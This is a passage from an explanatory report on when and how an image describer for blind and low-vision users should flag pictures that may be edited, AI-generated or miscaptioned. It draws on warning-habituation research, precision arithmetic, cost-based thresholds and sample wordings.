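A describer that knows a picture's original source could apply this result by saying, for example, "This picture comes from a website that describes itself as satire." Readers can check that statement, and it doesn't spoil the joke by explaining it. However, the experiment tested posts rather than descriptions of pictures, and the flag depended on a known publisher, so the result doesn't support guessing from a picture's style that it is satirical.

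### Warnings that people stop noticing

Most label experiments last a few minutes, but a blind or low-vision user may listen to a describer dozens of times a day. People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. The best measurements of habituation to computer warnings come from security research.

Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected data on more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland*. Chrome users ignored 23.2% of warnings about malicious software and 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Frequent false alarms may have taught people to ignore certificate warnings, but the two types of warning also describe different dangers. Design also mattered, since Firefox users ignored only 33% of that browser's certificate warnings.

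*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured how people habituate to security warnings by recording their brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

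Users would probably habituate to a describer that said "this image may have been edited" about most pictures. The sentence would rarely affect what they did next, and after a week they might stop taking it in. Changing the wording might help for a while, but users also need to recognise a flag quickly, and a warning that sounded different every time would make that harder. Using flags less often is the safer remedy. Security warnings differ from flags because they interrupt a task, and people click through them to continue. A listener doesn't have to dismiss a sentence in a description, so the browser percentages can't be used to predict how many flags a listener would ignore.

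### What carries over to a spoken description

None of these experiments used spoken warnings or was designed for screen reader users. Some of the effects probably go in the same direction for these users, since the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on sight. Someone who hears that fact-checkers dispute a claim has the same grounds for doubt as someone who reads it. A listener can also infer that a picture without a flag is fine.

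The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over to spoken descriptions. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner under the picture, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first. A listener can't overlook the first sentence of a description in the same way, so a spoken flag could have a larger effect. Participants could also check the pictures for themselves. In the German experiment, a fake picture of the boxer Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag showed the wrong facial tattoo, which might have made an observant viewer doubt it even without a label. A BLV listener has only the description, which could increase both the influence of a flag and the listener's trust in pictures that aren't flagged.

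Warnings may also have weaker effects, because experienced users know that describers make mistakes and may discount a flag. Those who move on early could miss a warning at the end of a description. Developers could test this by having BLV participants hear the same true and false posts with no notice, a neutral mention or a flag. The test should run for several weeks and measure belief in unflagged pictures as carefully as in flagged ones.

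### Few flags or many

The experiments suggest a tradeoff for designers. Users may assume an unflagged image is genuine if flags are rare, but they may ignore flags or become suspicious of everything if flags are common.

The first danger can be put into rough numbers. In the first headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, a warning lowered belief in a false headline by about 0.032, and the absence of a warning raised it by about 0.011. If *s* is the share of false items that get a warning, the average change in belief across all false items is

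$$-0.032\,s+0.011\,(1-s)$$

This is zero when *s* is about 26%. With fewer warnings than that, belief in false items would rise overall. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to think that someone is checking. The calculation also assumes that every false item is equally likely to get a warning, but a describer that looks only for AI won't flag miscaptioned photographs. For those photographs *s* is zero, so the warnings only increase belief in them, however many synthetic images the describer catches.

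The evidence that warnings cause general distrust is mixed. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels didn't reduce trust in news or journalists, and the British experiment found no significant increase in concern about online misinformation. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work in which measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. They also describe two studies of deepfake videos in which a warning made people doubt genuine and fake videos alike, because people couldn't tell them apart. A general reminder that "many online images are edited" would likewise give a BLV listener a reason to doubt images but no way to tell which ones to doubt.

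Adding more flags is therefore a poor way to reduce misplaced trust in unflagged pictures. Pennycook's "TRUE" stamps worked because readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant, and a describer can remove some of that doubt without confirming that anything is true. When a caption makes a claim that matters, such as the date of a flood, the describer can add "I haven't checked when this photo was taken." Users would soon ignore this sentence if it came with every picture, so the describer should use it only for pictures that someone is offering as evidence.

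## Calculating a threshold for flags

The threshold for flagging an image should balance the time users waste on unnecessary flags against the risk of missing misleading pictures. Simple arithmetic can estimate this threshold, although some of the inputs are guesses.

### One thousand pictures

Suppose a BLV user comes across 1,000 pictures over a few weeks. People have edited or generated 700 of them, not counting the camera's automatic processing. Twenty of the 1,000 are misleading, including 12 unedited photographs with false captions. AI made or altered 120 of the 1,000, including five of the misleading ones. These numbers are made up and serve only to compare rules.

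| Rule | Flags | Right | Wrong | Misleading pictures missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every picture | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 2% |
| Flag every edit | 700 | 8 | 692 | 12 | 1.1% |
| Flag every use of AI | 120 | 5 | 115 | 15 | 4.2% |
| Flag what a detector of misleading pictures finds | 67 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |

Flagging every edited picture in this feed would be right about 1% of the time (8 in 700), even if software could recognise every edit. Flagging pictures at random would be right 2% of the time, because unedited pictures are more likely to mislead (12 in 300, or 4%).

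The detector in the last row catches 90% of misleading pictures, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore finds 18 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms among the other 980. Nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong, because harmless pictures outnumber misleading ones by 49 to one. In general, for a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false alarm rate *a*,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+a\,(1-b)}$$

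The detector is also hypothetical. To catch 90% of misleading pictures, it would have to catch most false captions, which requires evidence beyond the pixels. Even detectors with the narrower job of recognising AI images wrongly flag about 4% to 42% of real images in *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) and an average of 16% in *REALIS* (2026).

### The same detector in different feeds

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and changes the share of misleading pictures.

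| Misleading pictures per 1,000 | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 16% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 5% |
| 20 | 27% | 10% |
| 80 | 61% | 33% |
| 230 | 84% | 63% |

So a detector that is useful on political news could be nearly useless in a family album. Its accuracy on a test set won't show this, because test sets often contain as many fakes as real pictures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector with a combination of five on 2,000 faces, half of them generated. Both were right 94.7% of the time, but the single detector wrongly flagged seven of the 1,000 real faces, while the combination wrongly flagged 66. If only 1% of the faces had been generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would have been correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

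*Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) met the same problem on Twitter. It used eye position as a filter, because faces from one older type of generator always have their eyes in the same place. The filter caught at least 99% of known fakes. It also flagged 1,181 profile pictures among 254,275 randomly chosen accounts. Two of the researchers inspected the flagged pictures and agreed that 54 were very likely generated, or 113 if they included less certain cases. The filter's precision was therefore only about 5% to 10%, even though it flagged less than half a percent of the accounts.

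### Measured shares

Nobody seems to have measured what share of online pictures is edited. Surveys instead estimate how many people edit their pictures, and their results differ. Medical Xpress' *Ninety percent of young women report using a filter* (2021) bases its figure on 175 young women and nonbinary people in Britain. PetaPixel's *One Third of 18 to 25-Year-Olds Edit Their Photos for Social Media* (2024) reports 33% from a company's survey of 778 people. Neither figure shows how many of a person's pictures are edited, or how heavily. In a survey by Youthscape, filters and lighting changes were the most common edits, while about 10% of young people smoothed their skin. The 700 in the example is therefore a guess, but probably a reasonable one for a feed full of selfies.

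The measured share of AI images depends on where researchers looked. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) classified 0.052% of Twitter profile pictures as generated faces. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge more than two million pictures from posts about the 2024 American election and classified about 12% as AI-generated.

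That 12% includes the model's false alarms. If GPT-4o caught 96% of AI pictures and wrongly named 4% of the others, the true share would be about 9%:

$$b=\frac{0.123-0.04}{0.96-0.04}\approx 0.09$$

These error rates are assumptions, chosen to fit the model's good score on a test set. The correction can matter a lot when AI content is rare. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which is about text, uncorrected detector counts greatly overestimated the amount of AI writing on the web before language models were in wide use.

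Setting a threshold for flagging misleading pictures requires an estimate of how common they are, and the best evidence covers only high-risk subjects. *Visual Misinformation on Facebook* (2023) found misinformation in 23% of 1,000 American political images from late 2020. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers judged posts from October 2025 about war, climate, health, migration and politics. About 25% of the posts on TikTok contained false or misleading claims, compared with 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. The researchers gave widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, so the sample is close to what people see on these subjects. But half the search terms were chosen from terms that often appear in misleading posts, and the sample included video and text as well as images.

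These shares are much too high for a whole feed, which also contains everyday photos of birthdays, pets and meals. A describer would do better to use several base rates, perhaps one for a friend's album and another for political posts from strangers.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Precision of 27% may be excellent or terrible, depending on what the mistakes cost. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a misleading picture, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the picture misleads with probability *p*, a flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and silence has an expected cost of *pM*. The flag is the better choice when

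$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, the describer should flag a picture that is more likely than not to mislead. If a miss is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of misleading is enough. This rule is standard in machine learning. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes it from earlier work by Elkan and notes that each case can have its own threshold when the harm from mistakes varies.

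Under this rule, the detector's 18 correct flags on the 1,000 pictures justify its 49 false alarms only if a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging every edit is justified only if a miss is more than 86 times as bad.

A flag can be pointless if false alarms are harmful enough. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) set the penalty for missing vandalism at 1 and varied the penalty for wrongly accusing an honest editor from 1 to 50. When the penalty for a wrong accusation was above 30, the best threshold in practice was 100%, so the program would never have accused anyone.

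The rule also needs a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that many classifiers produce scores that can rank cases but don't match how often each outcome occurs. Even a score that was accurate on a test set needs adjusting for the feed. Suppose that half the test pictures were misleading and that the detector gives a new picture a probability *q*. For a feed with base rate *b*, the adjusted probability *p* follows from

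$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If *q* is 90% and *b* is 2%, *p* is only about 16%, so a describer that reported "90% likely to be misleading" would greatly overstate the probability.

### From a holiday selfie to a news image

The costs below are again imaginary, and only their ratio matters.

| Picture | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Threshold if speech adds 1 to *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
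| Holiday selfie | 4 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Dating profile | 2 | 3 | 40% | 50% |
| Product photograph | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
| News image | 3 | 17 | 15% | 19% |

Missing a beauty filter on a friend's holiday selfie does almost no harm, but a false alarm suggests that the friend has been dishonest about her face. Even a correct label may be unfair to the person shown. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered portraits of 60 women to different degrees and randomly labelled half the images "edited". They concluded that such labels could have unintended social consequences for the women.

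On a dating profile, the same filter could mislead someone who is deciding whether to meet. If the describer thinks there is a 50% chance that the selfie misleads, it should flag the selfie on the profile but not in the friend's album. If the evidence suggests that software generated the whole person, *M* is far higher because the profile may belong to a scammer, so the threshold should be lower.

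A false alarm about a jumper's colour leads to little more than a question to the shop, whereas a miss could lead to a wasted purchase. For a news image, both mistakes are serious. People may panic or pass the story on if the describer misses a faked airport explosion, and someone may stay in a dangerous house if it flags a real flood photograph. That is why the news threshold in the table is only slightly lower than the jumper threshold.

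False alarms waste more time in speech than in text, because a listener has to hear each flag or interrupt the description, while a sighted reader can skip a small label. If a flag takes four seconds to hear, 700 of them take 47 minutes and 67 take less than five. A BLV participant told Ide and colleagues that an AI notice at the start of a video was welcome but that one running throughout would be "too much".

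Checking a false alarm takes much longer than hearing it. A sighted person can look at the picture again, while a BLV user may need to search the web or wait for a friend. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar burden in technical support forums, where blind users had to try each suggested fix through a screen reader and often undo it when it failed.

In the table, adding 1 to *F* raises the threshold most for the product photograph, from 20% to 33%, because its *F* was so low before. But BLV users also lose more from a miss, since they can't notice a bad join themselves. If their *M* rises in the same proportion as their *F*, the threshold stays the same. Only BLV users can say how the two compare, and nobody seems to have asked them in these terms.

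### Four policies for what users hear

Some lawmakers want companies to disclose every use of generative AI. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, would have required clear notices on whatever AI systems produce. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best case for this policy without endorsing it: people may have a right to know where content comes from, how a picture was made is often easier to establish than whether it misleads, and a neutral notice may provoke less resistance than a fact-check. Another advantage is that a describer can simply report a watermark or a signed record.

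But the use of AI is a poor guide to whether an image is deceptive. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated images or video in 2.6% of the misleading posts on Instagram and 7% on Facebook. On TikTok the figure was 24%, so a policy of flagging AI use would catch more there but would still miss most misleading posts.

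The alternative is to flag only what is likely to mislead, whatever tool was used. David Rand, a researcher on the 2023 paper, suggested to MIT Sloan that misleading AI content and misleading content made without AI could have different labels. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should indicate whether a change matters to the audience. This policy targets the harm itself and leaves most selfies unflagged. Its weakness is that a person or program must judge what a picture leads people to believe, which requires the caption and often a search. A mistaken flag also amounts to an accusation.

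A third policy is to tell BLV users what a sighted viewer would notice. One of the screen reader users interviewed by Das and colleagues came close to this view when she said that alt text could mention AI if a sighted person could easily tell. Fairness is a strong argument for this policy, because a visible watermark or a crude join is part of the picture, and omitting it gives BLV users less information than sighted viewers get. The describer also doesn't have to claim anything about hidden facts. But sighted viewers miss good fakes and believe false captions, so BLV users could be deceived in the same way. Sighted viewers also differ in what they notice, and a designer would have to decide whether to base the policy on a retoucher or on someone glancing at a phone.

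Finally, the user could set the level, as in the opt-in reports of filters and edits that Das and colleagues proposed. Under the cost rule, each person would choose a ratio of *F* to *M*. This is sensible because a picture editor and a teenager looking at friends' selfies need different ratios, and no designer knows their needs better than they do. But many people never open a settings menu, so the default would still determine what they hear. Users also can't easily judge whether they want a warning about false captions if they don't know that their describer misses them.

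The four pictures in this table test the policies. The friend's beauty filter uses AI. Someone turned the grey sky above a power station yellow by hand and posted the result as evidence of pollution. The composite of a politician and a fraudster was also made by hand, and the flood photograph is three years old.

| Policy | Beauty filter | Yellow sky | Composite | Miscaptioned flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
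| Disclose every use of AI | Mention | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Flag what is likely to mislead | Silence | Flag, if there is evidence of the change | Flag, if there is evidence of a join | Flag, if a search finds an earlier copy |
| Report what a sighted viewer would notice | Mention, if the skin looks unnatural | Describe the strange colour | Mention, if the joins show | Silence |
| Let the user set the level | Mention for those who opt in | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Flag only if the describer checks captions |

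A describer that followed the AI policy would flag only the friend's selfie, the least harmful of the four pictures. Only the policy based on misleading pictures can cover the flood photograph, so it is the best basis for flags. The other policies are more useful for deciding what to say without a warning. A describer can mention visible oddities because sighted people would see them, report AI use when the record is clear, and let users choose how much of this they hear.

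### More than yes or no

A describer with a single yes-or-no flag must either treat a smoothed cheek the same as a fake explosion or ignore the cheek. With graded output, it can say nothing, mention the edit neutrally, flag it, or give more detail when the user asks.

The gain is easy to calculate for the product photograph, with *F* at 1 and *M* at 4. Suppose that an unnecessary neutral mention costs only 0.2, because it is short and accuses nobody, and that a mention prevents half the harm when the picture does mislead. The expected costs are then

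$$\text{silence}=4p,\qquad\text{mention}=0.2(1-p)+2p,\qquad\text{flag}=1-p$$

Silence has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 9%, a mention does between 9% and 29%, and a flag does above that. At 20%, the threshold of the yes-or-no rule, silence and a flag each have an expected loss of 0.8, while a mention has an expected loss of 0.56.

A mention may prevent more than the half of the harm assumed here. In the 2025 experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, a plain statement that AI had generated an image lowered belief about as much as a warning that the image could mislead. But the cost of 0.2 may also be too low, because a neutral mention can make people doubt an honest picture.

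Grading would also improve the flags among the 1,000 pictures. Suppose the detector's 67 finds include 27 with strong evidence, 13 of which are misleading, and 40 with weak evidence, five of which are misleading. If the describer flags only the strong cases, the precision of its flags rises from 27% to 48%. For the other 40 pictures, it mentions the edit if there is one. If it only suspects the caption, it shouldn't call the picture edited, but it can state what it hasn't been able to check.

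Detail on request takes up no time unless a user asks for it, so the describer can include small edits, the AI tool's name and the strength of the evidence. It also gives BLV users something like the second look that sighted people take when a picture seems odd. But it can't replace a flag, because a user who has heard nothing suspicious has no reason to ask.

A setting that changes the mentions and leaves the flags on by default fits this scheme well. Users could choose to hear only the flags, or to hear about every visible filter too.

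### Sample descriptions

The threshold determines whether the describer flags an image, and the probability of manipulation should determine how confidently it words the flag. A news image with a 20% probability can be worth flagging, but four out of five such images would not be manipulated, so the flag has to say "may". The describer should say "probably" only when manipulation is more likely than not. A statement without either word needs direct evidence, such as a watermark or an earlier copy of the photograph.

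| Picture and evidence | Output | Sample description |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's selfie with very smooth skin | Silence | "A woman with long dark hair smiles on a balcony above the sea." |
| The same selfie on a dating profile | Neutral mention | "A woman with long dark hair smiles on a balcony above the sea. Her face looks retouched." |
| Jumper for sale, with strongly altered colours | Flag | "The real colour may differ, because this photo's colours look heavily adjusted. A dark green wool jumper lies on a white table." |
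| Power station; an earlier copy has a grey sky | Flag | "Someone has changed the sky in this photo from grey to yellow. It hangs over a power station with four chimneys." |
| Politician and fraudster; the shadows don't match | Flag | "This may be two photos joined together. A politician stands beside a convicted fraudster, but their shadows fall in different directions." |
| Airport explosion with an AI watermark | Flag | "AI made this picture, according to its watermark. It looks like a news photo of an explosion at an airport." |
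| Flood; a search finds a copy from three years ago | Flag | "This photo is at least three years old, so it can't show last night's flood. Brown water covers a street up to the car windows." |
| Flood; the describer can't search | Description with a limit | "Brown water covers a street up to the car windows. The caption reads 'Last night'. I can't tell from the picture when it was taken." |

Each flag comes first, identifies the doubtful part where possible, and gives a reason the user can follow up. One sentence is usually enough. A sighted participant asked Ide and colleagues for one-sentence flags because longer notices get lost on a busy page.

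If the user asks about the selfie, the describer could give the innocent explanations along with the suspicious one: "The skin shows almost no texture. That could come from a filter, makeup or soft focus." For the composite, it could say where each shadow falls and add that a second light source might explain the difference.

The word "manipulated" is better kept for flags. Wittenberg and colleagues describe a survey in which people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China judged how well nine labels fitted 20 kinds of content. People associated "manipulated" with misleading content, however it was made, and "AI-generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content misled. "Manipulated" is therefore too strong for a photo in which a friend's skin has been smoothed. Translations also need testing, because Chinese participants understood "artificial" very differently from the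 others.

The hardest wording is for pictures that get no flag. "No signs of manipulation found" sounds like a guarantee that the picture is authentic, even if the describer has only looked for one company's watermark. When a user asks whether a picture is real, a better answer is "I found no Google watermark, but I haven't looked for other signs of AI or for earlier copies. The picture could still be edited, generated or wrongly captioned." If the describer has searched for earlier copies, it could say "I found no earlier copy of this photo. It may be new, or the search may have missed one."

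The describer shouldn't offer "This post has no AI label" as reassurance, because Science Feedback found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample.

A general explanation belongs in the app's introduction and help page, so that users don't have to hear it with every picture. It could read: "I warn you when I have evidence that a picture may mislead. I miss many edits, AI pictures and false captions, so a picture may not be genuine even if I don't warn you."
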